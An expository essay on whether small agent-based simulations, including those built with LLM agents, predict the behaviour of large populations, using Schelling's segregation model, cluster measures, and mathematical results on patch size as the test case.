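# Do small simulations of AI agents predict large populations? Schelling's city-size result as a test case

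## Schelling's checkerboard and the question it raises about AI agents

An agent-based simulation is a computer model in which many individual agents follow rules and the researcher observes the resulting group behaviour instead of assuming it. Economists and sociologists have used such models for decades to study how neighbourhoods sort themselves, how opinions spread and how markets fluctuate. More recently, researchers have begun to build them with LLM agents, whose decisions come from a large language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots. At each step, the program sends the model a written description of an agent's situation and carries out the model's response. In EconAgent, a simulated economy, a language model decides each month whether each household works and how much it spends.

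Some of these simulations use LLM agents as stand-ins for people, while others matter because AI agents are themselves becoming a population. In *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025) point out that software is easy to copy, so a developer can spread the cost of training one system over "millions of instances". They expect large populations of agents to work as personal assistants and representatives. They argue that minor changes in the agents, or in who is connected to whom, can dramatically change the behaviour of the whole group. They recommend, among other things, open-ended simulations to find out how likely such dangers are, and studies of how well those simulations match real deployments.

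Most experiments are far smaller than the populations in the claims. They run tens to thousands of agents, because every decision requires a call to a language model. According to *Poor Man's Agentic Modeling* (Itkin, 2026), a single run with a thousand agents can cost tens of dollars and take tens of hours. If the cost grows in proportion, one run with a million agents would cost tens of thousands of dollars, and measuring how population size affects the outcome requires many runs at many sizes. Itkin considers that kind of study out of reach for most researchers. Only a few platforms have reached a million agents.

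So people reason from the small population to the large one. But an outcome seen when the number of agents, n, is 50 may not appear when n is 1,000,000. Social scientists ran into this problem long before language models, in a model that the economist Thomas Schelling worked out with coins and a sheet of paper around 1970.

### How the model works

Schelling wanted to know how much segregation could come from individual choices alone, with no law or landlord enforcing it. The famous version of his model appears in *Dynamic Models of Segregation* (Schelling, 1971).

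Schelling's model starts with agents of two types placed at random on a board of squares, one to a square, with roughly a quarter to a third of the squares left empty so that agents can move. An agent's neighbours are the occupants of the eight squares that touch its own (five at an edge, three in a corner). The neighbourhood size, w, is how many squares an agent looks in each direction, so here w = 1.

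Each agent has a tolerance threshold, τ, the minimum share of like neighbours it needs to stay where it is. Schelling usually set τ at one half. Empty squares don't count towards the share. An agent whose share is below τ moves to the nearest empty square where its share would be at least τ, with distance counted in horizontal and vertical steps. The agents take turns, and none of them anticipates the others' moves. The run ends when no agent's share is below τ.

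This is a threshold rule: an agent acts once the number or share of certain neighbours crosses a set value. (The name "tolerance" invites a mistake. A higher τ means a *less* tolerant agent.)

When an agent moves, it changes the surroundings of both its old neighbours and its new ones. A board of twelve squares is enough to show this. X and O are the two types of agent, a dot is an empty square, and τ is one half.

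```
     start        after one move    after two moves

     1 2 3 4         1 2 3 4            1 2 3 4
A    O O . X         O O . X            O O . X
B    O X . X         O . X X            O . X X
C    X . . X         X . . X            . X . X
```

At the start, only the X in B2 is unhappy. Three of its four neighbours are O's and the other is the X in C1, so its share of like neighbours is a quarter. The X in C1 is barely content, with a share of exactly half, because its two neighbours are the O in B1 and the X in B2.

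Now the X in B2 moves one step right to B3, where it is satisfied because three of its four neighbours are X's. But the X in C1 has lost its only X neighbour and has just an O beside it. It was satisfied before, and its preferences haven't changed, but now it has to move. It moves to C2, where it touches one O and one X, and every agent is satisfied. The number of places where an X touches an O has fallen from four to two, although no agent was trying to reduce it.

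The X in B2 could instead have moved down to C2, which was equally near and also good enough. The X in C1 would then have kept a like neighbour, and the run would have stopped after a single move. Hegselmann (2017) notes in *Thomas C. Schelling and James M. Sakoda*, a long history of the model, that Schelling gave no rule for such ties. On larger boards, arbitrary choices like this one constantly change the course of a run. After trying different orders of moving, Schelling thought that the order matters a great deal for the particular pattern but not very much for its general character.

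### What Schelling ran by hand

In the earliest published version, *Models of Segregation* (Schelling, 1969), the agents stand in a line rather than on a board, 35 of each type, in an order taken from a column of random digits. Each agent's neighbors are the four nearest agents on either side (w = 4), and it needs at least half of those eight to be of its own type. An agent that doesn't have enough moves to the nearest point on the line where it would, taking a place between two others.

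Twenty-six of the 70 agents were unhappy at the start, by the 1971 paper's count. After each of them had taken a turn, eight others had become unhappy. Those eight then moved, and everyone was content. The line had sorted into six solid groups, of 8, 15, 10, 15, 16 and 6 agents.

The groups averaged about twelve, although groups of five or a strict alternation of the two types would have satisfied everybody. Agents who needed half their neighbours to be like them ended up with 81.5 percent, and thirty of the seventy had no neighbour of the other type. When Schelling shortened the agents' view to three neighbours on either side, the same starting line settled into ten groups averaging seven, so group size clearly depended partly on how far the agents looked.

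Schelling's two-dimensional version used a board of 13 rows and 16 columns with 138 agents on it. In the random starting position, about half of the average agent's neighbours were like itself, and 43 agents were unhappy. He played it out twice from this position. When he worked outwards from the centre, at least four-fifths of the average agent's neighbours ended up being of its own type, and the proportion of agents with no unlike neighbour rose from about 10 percent to about 40 percent. The result was more extreme when he worked from the upper left corner, with two-thirds of the agents having no unlike neighbour.

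Schelling also varied the threshold. When agents needed only about a third of their neighbours to be like them, like neighbours outnumbered unlike ones by less than 1.5 to 1, but when they needed half, the ratio was more than 4 to 1. In another variant, each agent wanted three of its own type among the eight surrounding squares and did not care whether the other five were empty or held the other type. Even this seemingly modest demand produced boards where just over 75 percent of neighbours were alike.

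The 8×8 board that many later accounts describe comes from Schelling's 1978 book, *Micromotives and Macrobehavior*. *Thomas Schelling, methodological subversive* (Sethi, 2017) sets out the procedure. Schelling starts with 60 agents in an alternating pattern, with the four corners empty, and each agent needs more than a third of its neighbours to be like itself. All the agents are content, so none of them moves. Schelling then removes 20 agents at random and puts five back in random empty squares. A few of the 45 agents now on the board are unhappy, and the alternating pattern breaks down from there. Schelling got a highly segregated board every time he repeated the exercise.

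The social psychologist James Sakoda published a checkerboard model a few months before Schelling, though it goes back to a 1949 dissertation. It had even fewer agents than Schelling's, with two groups of six on an 8×8 board. Hegselmann credits Sakoda with seeing that arbitrary features of the set-up, perhaps including the size of the board, could produce artefacts.

Schelling wrote that the 70 agents who fit on a line across a typewriter page seemed to be "a large enough linear sample", provided the two types were about equal in number. He was more cautious about the board, writing, "My samples have been too small, so far, to allow serious generalizations". He may have meant that he had tried too few boards, as well as that the board was too small. He did not expect the percentages to carry over to any real city, but he thought that comparisons might, such as how the result changes when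 one group becomes a smaller minority.

Schelling's main conclusion was that collective results need not resemble what any individual wants, so an observer who sees a segregated city usually cannot infer that its residents wanted segregation. This conclusion has held up well under different assumptions about agents' preferences. In *Schelling's Spatial Proximity Model of Segregation Revisited*, Pancs and Vriend (2003) gave every agent a strict preference for a perfectly mixed neighbourhood, and segregation still emerged.

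### Few agents and many

A simulation can mislead in two ways. First, its agents may not behave like the real ones. A coin that moves when fewer than half its neighbours match is a poor model of a family looking for a house, and a bigger board won't make it a better one. Second, even if the agents are accurate copies, a small group of them may not behave like a large one.

Researchers who use LLM agents to imitate people have to worry first about whether the agents behave like them. This problem looks less severe for claims about AI agents, because the researcher can often run the same model that companies deploy, though the instructions, tools and memory will usually differ. There is still a gap in numbers, with a few dozen copies in the experiment and perhaps millions outside it. Schelling's model can test the effect of that gap alone, because the researcher can keep the rule exactly as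 it is and change only the number of agents.

A finite-size effect is a feature of a simulated outcome that changes or disappears as the number of agents grows. Some are easy to spot, such as those caused by the edges of the board, where agents have fewer neighbours. Edge squares make up 44 percent of an 8×8 board (28 of 64) but only 4 percent of a 100×100 board, so any effect of the edges on the small board will mostly vanish on the large one.

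The choice of what to measure is a less obvious danger. Schelling's numbers are nearly all local measures, which are quantities averaged over agents' immediate surroundings, such as the share of like neighbours. He took no whole-population measures, which describe the population as one object, for instance by the share of the city that a single cluster covers. He acknowledged judging by eye that the board as a whole had split into territories, and even advised readers to practise drawing boundaries on a random board first, to see how easily they would find "segregated areas" where there are none.

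A small board and a large city can have a practically identical average share of like neighbours even when only the small board is divided. In a footnote, Schelling worked out that one of his finished boards had the same neighbour count as an endless board tiled with 7×7 blocks of alternating type. On his board of 208 squares, territories of that size amount to a divided town. A fully occupied city of a million residents tiled the same way would have about twenty thousand such blocks, and no resident would live more than a few doors from the other type. The average share of like neighbours on a small board therefore cannot show whether a large city divides. That depends on whether the territories grow with the city or stay the same size. Singh, Vainchtein and Weiss (2007) ran much larger boards in *Schelling's Segregation Model* and found that the city-wide division Schelling had seen appears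 only on small ones.

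## The finding that city-wide segregation appears only in small cities

When Singh and colleagues first circulated their result in 2007, they compared small and large cities mostly through pictures of finished boards. The 2009 journal version adds counts. For these, they ran an 8×8 city and a 100×100 city a hundred times each at several vacancy levels and measured how segregated each city became.

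### The rule and the starting board

In their version, an agent is content if at least T of the eight squares around it hold agents of its own type. They tried T = 3, 4 and 5. With T at 1 or 2, nearly all the agents are content before anyone moves, and with T at 6 or more, unhappy agents have almost nowhere to move. They left between 2 and 33 percent of the squares vacant. The board wraps around, with the right edge joined to the left and the top to the bottom, so every agent has eight surrounding squares and even a small board has no edge effects.

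The program picks an unhappy agent of one type at random and moves it to a random empty square where it will be content. It then does the same for the other type, and alternates until no such move is left. Agents can jump across the city, whereas Schelling's went to the nearest square that suited them. This difference probably doesn't explain why the large city failed to divide. In *The Varieties of Schelling Model Experience*, Boke, Sorochkin and colleagues (2025) compared 54 versions of the moving rules and found that going to the nearest suitable place left thin, finger-like clusters, while searching at random produced more consolidated ones. Their agents saw much further than Schelling's, but if the same holds for agents who see only eight squares, random jumps should have helped the large city to divide.

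T is a count, so empty squares make it harder for an agent to meet. If all eight neighbouring squares are full, three like neighbours make up 37.5 percent, which fits the rule in Schelling's book that more than a third must be alike. But when a third of the city is vacant, an agent has only about five neighbours. It would then need two like neighbours under the book's rule, but still needs three under T = 3. This is closer to Schelling's 1971 variant, in which an agent always needs three neighbours of its own type.

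Each run began with the two types of agent alternating in a perfect checkerboard. The program removed equal numbers of each type at random to make the vacancies, then shuffled the agents inside two 3×3 blocks. According to Singh and colleagues, a completely random start leads to similar final boards, except when there are few vacancies.

The exception arises because a checkerboard is unusually stable at T = 3. Each agent on it has four like neighbours, one at each corner, and needs only three, so it becomes unhappy only if at least two are missing. With 2 percent of the squares vacant, that happens to about one agent in 400. Hardly any agents outside the two shuffled blocks have a reason to move, and most of the original pattern survives. Schelling needed many more vacancies to start the process. With 33 percent of the squares vacant, about 40 percent of the agents become unhappy.

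### Two clusters in one city, fifty-five in the other

A cluster is a group of same-type agents whose squares touch at a side or a corner. The paper's main comparison uses two measures of the whole population: the number of clusters and the average cluster's share of all agents. In any single run, the second is one divided by the first (if there are four clusters, the average one holds a quarter of the agents), so the two measures amount to one piece of evidence.

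At T = 3, most runs of the 8×8 city ended with two clusters, one of each type, whatever the level of vacancy. The 100×100 city ended with an average of 22 clusters when 24 percent of the squares were vacant, and 55 when 33 percent were. At 33 percent, the arithmetic looks like this:

| | 8×8 city | 100×100 city |
|---|---|---|
| Agents (n) | about 43 | about 6,700 |
| Clusters | 2 | 55 |
| Agents in the average cluster | about 21 | about 120 |
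| Share of all agents | one half | 1.8 percent |

The average cluster in the large city has nearly six times as many agents as the average cluster in the small city, but its share of the city is about 1/27 as large.

A projection from the small city could have been too low or too high. If clusters had kept their share of the population, the large city would have had two, with more than 3,000 agents each. If they had kept their size, it would have had over 300. It actually had 55, probably because the small board didn't leave clusters enough room to reach their usual size. The large city's 10,000 squares gave each cluster about 180 on average, including vacancies, while the entire 8×8 board has only 64.

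Counting clusters has a serious flaw, which Singh and colleagues themselves point out. Because corners count as touching, all the X's on a checkerboard form one cluster and all the O's form another. A perfectly mixed city therefore scores two, the same as a city split down the middle.

This makes the number of clusters a misleading way to compare vacancy levels at T = 3. In the large city, the number falls roughly in proportion to the cube of the vacancy rate, which fits the figures of 55 and 22, because more of the checkerboard survives when there are fewer vacancies. The lower count would suggest that the city with fewer vacancies is more divided, but the paper concludes that more vacancies bring more segregation at T = 3, and the length of the boundary between the types supports this.

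The comparison between the two cities at 33 percent vacancy is more reliable. So many agents are unhappy at the start that the checkerboard can't stay as it is, and a random start gives much the same result. An average could still hide one giant cluster among dozens of small ones, but the researchers looked at the finished large boards and saw local grouping and no city-wide division.

Other researchers had noticed the same thing. Stauffer and Schulze (2007), in *Urban and Scientific Segregation*, wrote that Schelling's hand-run boards were too small to show whether clusters would keep growing on larger ones. They credited Dejan Vinković and Alan Kirman with showing, in 2006, that the clusters stay small. Stauffer and Schulze argued that Schelling's original model can explain a few households of one group surrounded by the other, but not Harlem, where hundreds of thousands of Black New Yorkers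 lived in one district. Bruch and Narayan (2010), in *Scale Effects in Segregation Processes*, reported preliminary evidence that the same tolerance may produce more segregation in smaller cities.

### Why the agents stop moving

A divided city has a short boundary between its two types. Singh and colleagues proved that every legal move in their model shortens that boundary, so movement must eventually end.

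To measure the boundary, go through the agents one at a time, count how many of the eight squares around each one do *not* hold its own type, and add up the counts. The total is the perimeter, P. A contact between an X and an O enters the total twice, once from each side, and a contact between an agent and an empty square enters once. Since every agent has eight surrounding squares,

P = 8n − 2C,

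where C is the number of touching pairs of the same type.

Suppose an unhappy agent with *a* like neighbours, where *a* < T, moves to a square where it has *b* like neighbours, where *b* ≥ T. The city loses *a* matching pairs and gains *b*, so P falls by 2(*b* − *a*), which is at least 2. For example, an agent that leaves one like neighbour and finds four shortens the perimeter by 6.

P starts at no more than 8n and cannot go below zero, so no run can last longer than 4n moves. For the 100×100 city with a third of its squares vacant, the limit is about 26,800 moves. Runs at T = 3 took 3,596 moves on average.

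The proof depends on agents responding to the number of like neighbours they have. Under Schelling's usual rule, agents respond to the share instead, and a move can lengthen the boundary. For example, an agent who wants at least half its neighbours to be alike is unhappy if only two out of five are. It would be content in a place where one out of two is alike, but moving there would leave the city with one fewer matching pair.

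Even where every move shortens the boundary, the agents may stop long before it is as short as it could be. An agent with three like neighbours could shorten it by moving to a square with six, but at T = 3 the agent is already content and stays where it is. Singh, Vainchtein and Weiss (2010), in *Limit Sets for Natural Extensions of Schelling's Segregation Model*, note that in their earlier work every legal move lowers P, but the rules also forbid many moves that would lower it. Stauffer and Schulze give a simple case in which each agent in a cluster has at least four neighbours of its own type. None has a reason to leave, so the cluster never breaks up from within, however small it is.

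By the time everyone is content, the clusters usually stretch across the whole city on an 8×8 board, but on a 100×100 board each cluster is still only a small part of the city.

### When large cities do divide

The small-city result belongs to T = 3. One more required neighbour can be enough to overturn it.

At T = 4, an agent on a checkerboard has exactly as many like neighbours as it needs. Losing one makes it unhappy, and even with 2 percent of the squares vacant, this happens to about 8 percent of agents. The checkerboard breaks down, and Singh and colleagues found that the 100×100 city then settles into a few solid clusters that stretch from one side to the other. Nearly 40 percent or more of agents have their own type on all eight sides, compared with about 10 percent at T = 3. This distinguishes the clusters from a leftover checkerboard, which would also stretch across the city.

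More vacancies make the clusters smaller here, the opposite of their effect at T = 3. The number of clusters grows almost in proportion to the vacancy rate, and when a third of the city is vacant, it forms a patchwork of medium-sized areas. So whether a large city divides depends on the combination of threshold and vacancy rate.

At T = 5 with few vacancies, agents hardly move under the original rule, because most are unhappy but have no suitable empty square to go to. The researchers therefore changed the rule to let agents of opposite types swap places. One very large cluster of each type then formed, and scattered unhappy agents remained outside. In the 2010 follow-up, Singh and colleagues tried agents who always prefer more neighbours of their own type, however many they already have. These agents also gathered mostly into one or two large, winding clusters on a 100×100 board.

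Large cities can also become segregated if contented residents keep moving. Stauffer and Schulze describe a version in which agents may also make moves that leave them no better or worse off, and the single-type areas grow without limit. They also describe an earlier model by the sociologist F. L. Jones, which produces very large segregated areas by removing a few people at random and filling the gaps with people who will be content there. Real people do leave homes they like, for a job or a marriage, so these versions may be more realistic than one in which everyone stays put once they are content.

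A board of a million squares can also divide. In *Statistical physics of the Schelling model of segregation*, Dall'Asta, Castellano and Marsili (2007) used a looser moving rule and few vacancies, and their simulation ended with two areas that spanned the whole board. The typical width of an area grew with the square root of time. At that rate, a board twice as wide takes about four times as long to divide, so a researcher who stopped a large run too early could mistake slow division for no division.

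The 2009 paper supports the conclusion that an 8×8 board gives the wrong picture of a 100×100 one when agents need three like neighbours out of eight and stop moving for good once they have them. "Large cities don't divide" is too broad a reading of that result.

### Why some measures never show the difference

Also in 2009, Fossett and Dietrich reported in *Effects of City Size, Shape, and Form, and Neighborhood Size and Shape* that segregation in models of this kind does not vary with city size, but does vary, in complicated ways, with the number of neighbours each agent can see. This appears to contradict Singh and colleagues.

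Both findings can be right if one concerns local measures and the other concerns measures of the whole population. Laying four copies of a finished 100×100 board together makes a 200×200 board. Because the original board wraps around at its edges, every agent has the same surroundings as before. Every local measure is unchanged, but a cluster that made up 2 percent of the original city makes up only half a percent of the new one, unless it joins its own copy across a seam.

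A researcher who simulates only one city size would see no sign of this. Boke and colleagues sorted their 54 rule variants into three classes according to how segregation responds to the threshold. They first measured segregation by the average share of like neighbours, then by measures based on clusters, and got the same classes each time. Their boards were about 100 squares wide, but agents could see ten squares in every direction, so relative to what the agents could see, the boards were about as small as Schelling's 8×8.

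The size check in the 2009 paper has a related weakness. Singh and colleagues ran cities of 50×50, 100×100 and 200×200 and found that the results barely changed. The finished boards and the graphs look alike across sizes, but the graphs show only two measures, both local: the perimeter per agent and the number of agents with their own type on all eight sides. If clusters at 33 percent vacancy still average about 120 agents in the 200×200 city, it should have around 220 of them, each with less than half a percent of the population. The paper's statement that nothing new happens above 100×100 would then be true of agents' immediate surroundings, but each cluster's share of the population would still fall as the city grew.

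Still, a moderately sized simulation did predict a larger one here. Someone who had run only the 50×50 city, with fewer than 1,700 agents at the highest vacancy, could have given nearly the right perimeter per agent for a city sixteen times as populous. They would also have known roughly what its finished map would look like. The 8×8 board is smaller than the areas that form on larger boards, so it cannot show where they stop growing.

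A newer study, Rifaki's *Absence of critical scaling in the Schelling segregation model* (2026), extends the range of board sizes, running from 20×20 to 320×320. Each run started from a random arrangement with 90 percent of the squares occupied, and used a threshold based on the share of like neighbours. Rifaki measured segregation by the average share of like neighbours, rescaled so that a random city scores 0 and a fully segregated one scores 1. With eight neighbours per agent, segregation by this local measure set in at almost the same threshold on every board, between 0.271 and 0.278, so the smallest city (400 squares) was a good guide to the largest (102,400 squares).

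When the agents could see further, however, the larger city was more segregated, and a local measure detected the difference. With a neighbourhood size of w = 4, which gives each agent 80 surrounding squares, and τ = 0.347, the segregation score averaged about 0.15 on a 40×40 board and 0.52 on an 80×80 board. This happened because the threshold at which segregation sets in shifts slightly with the size of the board when agents see this far. The threshold was about 0.362 for the 40×40 city and 0.348 for the 80×80 one, so τ = 0.347 was clearly below it in the smaller city and almost at it in the larger one.

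Those two boards also gave a misleading trend. The variance of the score between runs rose from 0.066 at 40×40 to 0.116 at 80×80. On the larger boards that Rifaki added, it fell to 0.012 at 160×160 and 0.00027 at 320×320. Running a model at several sizes and fitting how the outcome changes is called finite-size scaling, and a researcher who applied it to only the first two boards would have wrongly predicted that larger cities are less predictable.

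The 2009 claim about realistic cities is also a projection from a small simulation to a large population. The largest board had 40,000 squares, not all of them occupied, so a city of a million people is more than 25 times larger than any population simulated. Similar results at three sizes make the claim plausible, but ruling out a change at some larger size would require knowing what stops a segregated area from growing.

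## What sets the size of a segregated area

A segregated area stops growing when no agent along its border has a reason to move. When this happens depends on how far the agents near the border can see and how many like neighbours they need, and neither changes with the size of the city. So in many versions of Schelling's model, the agents' rule for moving determines the patch size, which is the typical extent of an area occupied by one type of agent when movement stops. A city no larger than one patch looks completely divided, while a much larger city contains many patches of each type.

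Simulation alone can't settle whether patch size stays constant as the population grows, because there is always a larger population left to test. Since 2012, mathematicians have proved that patch size stays constant in some versions of the model but not in others.

### Why patches on a ring stop growing

Brandt, Immorlica and colleagues (2012), in *An Analysis of One-Dimensional Schelling Segregation*, gave the first proof for agents who never make mistakes. They put n agents on a ring with no empty places and used a fair coin toss to give each agent one of two types. Each agent looks w places in each direction and is happy if at least half of the 2w + 1 agents it sees, counting itself, are of its own type (τ = 1/2). When two unhappy agents of opposite types are picked at random, they swap places.

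With w = 4, this is the requirement Schelling used for the 70 agents on a line. An agent needs five of the nine to be its own type, meaning itself and four of its eight neighbours.

The proof depends on what Brandt and colleagues call a firewall, a run of at least w + 1 agents of one type. When w = 4, five X's in a row form a firewall. Any two of them are at most four places apart, so each has the other four in its neighborhood. Counting itself, each X is therefore in a neighborhood with at least five X's out of nine agents, which is enough to keep it happy whoever lives outside the run, so none of the five will ever leave.

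Firewalls also grow. The agent just beyond the end of an X firewall is an O with four X's on that side. If the four agents on its other side are all O's, it belongs to an O firewall. Otherwise it has at most four O's in view, counting itself, and it needs five. It is therefore unhappy, and when it swaps with an unhappy X from elsewhere, the X firewall gains a member. The X firewall keeps growing this way until it reaches an O firewall. The agents on both sides of that border are all happy, so the border never moves again.

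The length of a patch therefore depends on the distance from one firewall to the next one of the opposite type. A few firewalls exist from the start by luck, but most develop from places where one type happens to have a surplus, which coin tosses often produce. Brandt and colleagues show that any stretch of 6w agents has a fixed chance of containing an area in which X's outnumber O's by more than √w in every agent's view. The O's inside that area are unhappy and tend to leave, which makes it more solidly X. But unhappy X's just outside may leave too, which reduces the surplus. The area is sure to become a firewall if, at every moment, there are at least as many X's outside still waiting to leave as O's inside still waiting to leave.

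This is an old vote-counting problem. If the winner has *a* votes, the loser has *b*, and the ballots are counted in random order, the chance that the winner leads throughout the count is (*a* − *b*)/(*a* + *b*). Here the total is around w and the surplus around √w, so the chance is roughly 1/√w at each end of the area, or 1/w for both ends together. An X firewall therefore appears about once in every w stretches, each 6w long, so the distance to one is on the order of w².

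None of these steps depends on n, the number of agents on the ring. Brandt and colleagues conclude that the average patch length is at most a constant times w², however large n is, and that much longer patches are exponentially rare. They add that this doesn't contradict studies of small communities, but that the results of those studies need not generalise to larger populations.

Immorlica, Kleinberg and colleagues (2015), in *Exponential Segregation in a Two-Dimensional Schelling Model with Tolerant Individuals*, mention a bound proportional to w, which is tighter than w². Holden and Sheffield (2018), in *Scaling limits of the Schelling model*, described the final pattern for a version in which an unhappy agent changes type instead of swapping. If the ring is measured in units of w, the pattern of patches approaches a limit as w grows, and every patch in that limit is longer than one unit.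 The groups on Schelling's line fit this reasonably well, at about 3w when w was 4 and 2.3w when w was 3, though both figures come from a single starting line.

### More tolerant agents, larger patches

A threshold of exactly one half is a special case. In *Digital Morphogenesis via Schelling Segregation*, Barmpalias, Elwes and Lewis-Pye (2013) kept the ring and the swaps and worked out what happens at almost all other thresholds, for large w and much larger n.

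| Tolerance threshold (τ) | What happens on a large ring | Patch length |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.353 | Hardly anyone ever moves | A few agents, as at the start |
| Between 0.353 and 1/2 | Rare unhappy agents set off long cascades | Exponential in w |
| Exactly 1/2 | Firewalls form all along the ring | Proportional to w |
| Above 1/2 | Agents keep swapping until the ring has split in two | About half the ring |

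The second row is surprising because lowering τ from 0.50 to 0.45 makes every agent easier to satisfy, yet produces much longer patches when w is large.

Cascades start where an agent is unhappy, and tolerant agents are seldom unhappy. Suppose w = 200, so each agent sees 401 places, including its own. At τ = 0.45, it needs 181 of them to hold its own type, and in a random starting arrangement about one agent in 50 falls short. At τ = 0.40, it needs 161, and only about one in 41,000 falls short. Each cascade spreads outwards until it meets one of the opposite type, so cascades that start further apart spread further and leave longer patches. Barmpalias and colleagues prove that throughout this range a higher τ gives shorter patches, as long as w is large enough.

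Tolerance makes patches longer, but very tolerant agents produce no segregation at all because stable stretches of agents stop the cascades. A stretch of w + 1 neighbouring agents is stable if it contains enough agents of one type to keep all of them happy, regardless of who is outside it. A firewall is the extreme case, where the whole stretch is one type. A cascade cannot get past a stable stretch of the opposite type.

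At w = 100 and τ = 0.40, about one agent in 550 is unhappy, so cascades begin fairly often. Almost nothing stops them, because a stable stretch needs 81 of its 101 agents to be alike, and the chance of that in a random arrangement is less than one in a billion. At τ = 0.30, fewer than one agent in 300 million is unhappy, so cascades rarely begin. Any that did would run into a stable stretch almost at once, because one needs only 61 of its 101 agents to be alike, which happens about one time in twenty.

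The boundary at 0.353 is where the two become equally rare. According to Barmpalias and colleagues, the number of unhappy agents for each stable stretch changes with w roughly as

[(1/2 − τ)^(1 − 2τ) / (1 − τ)^(2 − 2τ)]^w.

As w grows, stable stretches come to outnumber unhappy agents if the quantity in square brackets is less than 1, and the reverse happens if it is greater than 1. It equals 1 at τ ≈ 0.353. At τ = 0.40 it is only about 1.17, but 1.17 to the power of 100 is in the millions.

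When τ is above one half, an X and an O who live side by side can't both be happy. Suppose w = 4 and τ = 0.6, so that an agent needs at least six of the nine places in view, including its own, to hold its own type. If the X is happy, it sees at most three O's. The O next door sees eight of the same nine places and one new one, so it sees at most four O's, counting itself, and is unhappy. Every border therefore has at least one agent who wants to leave.

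Barmpalias and colleagues let unhappy agents swap whenever neither ends up with fewer like neighbours than before. They show that some series of these swaps leads from any arrangement to a ring split into one block of X's and one block of O's, and that a ring split this way stays split. Because the swaps are random, the ring must eventually reach this state. The result holds with a probability that approaches 1 as n grows, so large populations at these thresholds eventually divide completely, but the proof puts no limit on how long this takes.

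### How many agents it takes to see the limit

Between 0.353 and one half, patches have a fixed size, so a large enough ring is a patchwork. But "large enough" may be out of reach. With τ = 0.40, the share of agents who are unhappy in a random starting arrangement falls off like this:

| Neighbourhood size (w) | Unhappy at the start |
|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in 550 |
| 200 | 1 in 41,000 |
| 300 | 1 in 2.8 million |

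These figures understate the distances between cascades, because agents who live close together share most of their neighbours and so tend to be unhappy together.

With w = 100, a ring of 100,000 agents starts with about 180 unhappy ones. They are clumped, but several cascades can begin in different places, so a researcher would see roughly what happens on larger rings. With w = 300, a ring of a million agents starts with only 0.36 unhappy agents on average, so at least 64 percent of such rings have none. In those rings nobody moves, and the city keeps its random initial mix. On a ring of many billions, the same agents would sort themselves into patches millions of places long.

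Schelling's small board suggested more division than a large one shows, but this million-agent ring errs in the opposite direction and would suggest no segregation at all. A ring of intermediate size could give yet another answer. If it contains just one clump of unhappy agents, the cascade that starts there meets no competing one, and in the version where agents change type it can spread all the way round and leave every agent the same type. The agents are the same in all three cases. Whether a population is small depends on the size of the patches its rule produces, so even a million agents can be a small population.

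Simulating only one value of w can also hide a change in how patch size depends on w. For any given w, patches shrink smoothly as τ rises to one half, with no abrupt change at that point. But as w increases, patches grow in proportion to w at τ = 0.50 and exponentially just below one half. Someone who worked only with Schelling's w = 4 would have had little chance of noticing this difference. Barmpalias and colleagues showed it by simulating rings of a million agents at τ = 0.48 and τ = 0.50, first with w = 1,500 and then with w = 3,000.

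### From the ring to a board

Two-dimensional boards resemble cities more than rings do, but proofs for them took longer. These proofs also change the model so that an unhappy agent switches to the other type instead of moving. The switch can represent a dissatisfied resident leaving the city and someone of the other type moving in from outside. Barmpalias, Elwes and Lewis-Pye (2013), in *Tipping Points in Schelling Segregation*, suggest another interpretation, in which agents stay where they are and give in to peer pressure, for instance about whether to smoke.

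On the ring, the same results hold for swapping and flipping when the threshold is below one half. Above one half, swapping splits the ring into two blocks because it preserves the number of X's and O's. Flipping can change those numbers, and the ring ends up with a single type.

For the board, Immorlica and colleagues studied thresholds slightly below one half and proved that the average patch has a radius exponential in w². The square appears because an agent on a board sees (2w + 1)² places instead of 2w + 1, and the more places it sees, the less likely it is that chance alone will leave it in too small a minority. If τ = (1 − ε)/2, the average radius is at least e^(cε²w²) for some constant c. The exponent grows with ε, so here too patches get larger as agents become more tolerant.

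A cascade is harder to start on a board than on a ring. An unhappy agent on the ring has a reasonable chance of starting one, but on a board it usually causes only a few nearby flips before everyone is content again. Immorlica and colleagues found that a spreading patch has to begin in a neighborhood slightly more lopsided than is needed to make an agent unhappy. They call agents in such neighborhoods "viral". Viral agents are much rarer than unhappy ones, but not so rare that patch size stops being exponential in w². Once a patch has started, it spreads in every direction until it reaches a place where the other type is dense enough to stop it.

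Their proof covered only a narrow range of thresholds. Omidvar and Franceschetti (2017), in *Self-organized Segregation on the Grid*, extended it to all thresholds between 0.433 and one half. For thresholds between 0.344 and 0.433, they proved a slightly weaker result, that the large areas are almost entirely one type, with a few agents of the other type scattered inside.

Both results were about averages, so most agents could still live in small patches while a few in enormous ones raised the average. Omidvar and Franceschetti (2018), in *Improved Intolerance Intervals and Size Bounds for a Schelling-Type Spin System*, ruled this out for the range from 0.433 to one half by showing that if w is large enough, any given agent almost surely ends up in an exponentially large patch.

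They also put an upper limit on the size of patches, which matters more for the question of city size. This limit is exponential too, but it doesn't depend on the size of the board. So a large enough board is never covered by one type and ends up as a patchwork, as the ring does.

The boards have to be very large, though. In one of the 2017 simulations, a million agents live on a 1000×1000 board with w = 10 and τ = 0.42, and the final map shows large areas of each type. About 350 of them would be unhappy at the start. If the agents could see twenty squares in each direction instead of ten, the proportion would drop to about one in 40 billion, and a board would have to be about 200,000 squares wide to contain one unhappy agent on average.

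Large boards don't always divide into two territories. With τ below one quarter, almost nobody ever flips. When the two types have different thresholds, one of them can take over. On the ring, *Tipping Points* shows that if one type's threshold is below one half and the other's is above it, the more tolerant type takes over completely, regardless of which was more common at the start. *Unperturbed Schelling Segregation in Two or Three Dimensions* (Barmpalias, Elwes and Lewis-Pye, 2015) reports similar takeovers on boards.

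The two papers give different impressions of how far to trust a simulation. According to the earlier paper, neither a takeover nor a standstill may be visible when w and n are small. According to the later one, fairly small values of w are generally enough for a clear outcome, as shown on 600×600 boards where agents see as little as two squares in each direction. That claim makes sense for agents who see so little, because many of them are unhappy at the start and, with 360,000 agents, a takeover has plenty of places to begin. It wouldn't carry over to agents who see twenty squares.

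None of these theorems covers the boards in the 2009 paper, where agents see one square in each direction and move into vacancies. The best evidence about what stops a patch on those boards still comes from simulation. Rifaki calculated how many other agents become unhappy when one agent leaves its square. At τ = 0.30, the average is 0.37. Each of those agents leaves in turn and causes another 0.37 departures, and so on, so the whole chain comes to 1/(1 − 0.37), or about 1.6 departures. Rifaki checked this by moving a single contented agent on a finished 80×80 board and counting the resulting departures, 2,000 times at each threshold. The counts were within 15 percent of the calculation up to τ = 0.325. From 0.375 upwards, the calculation predicted about twice as many departures as occurred. At every threshold, typically no agent moved other than the one Rifaki had moved.

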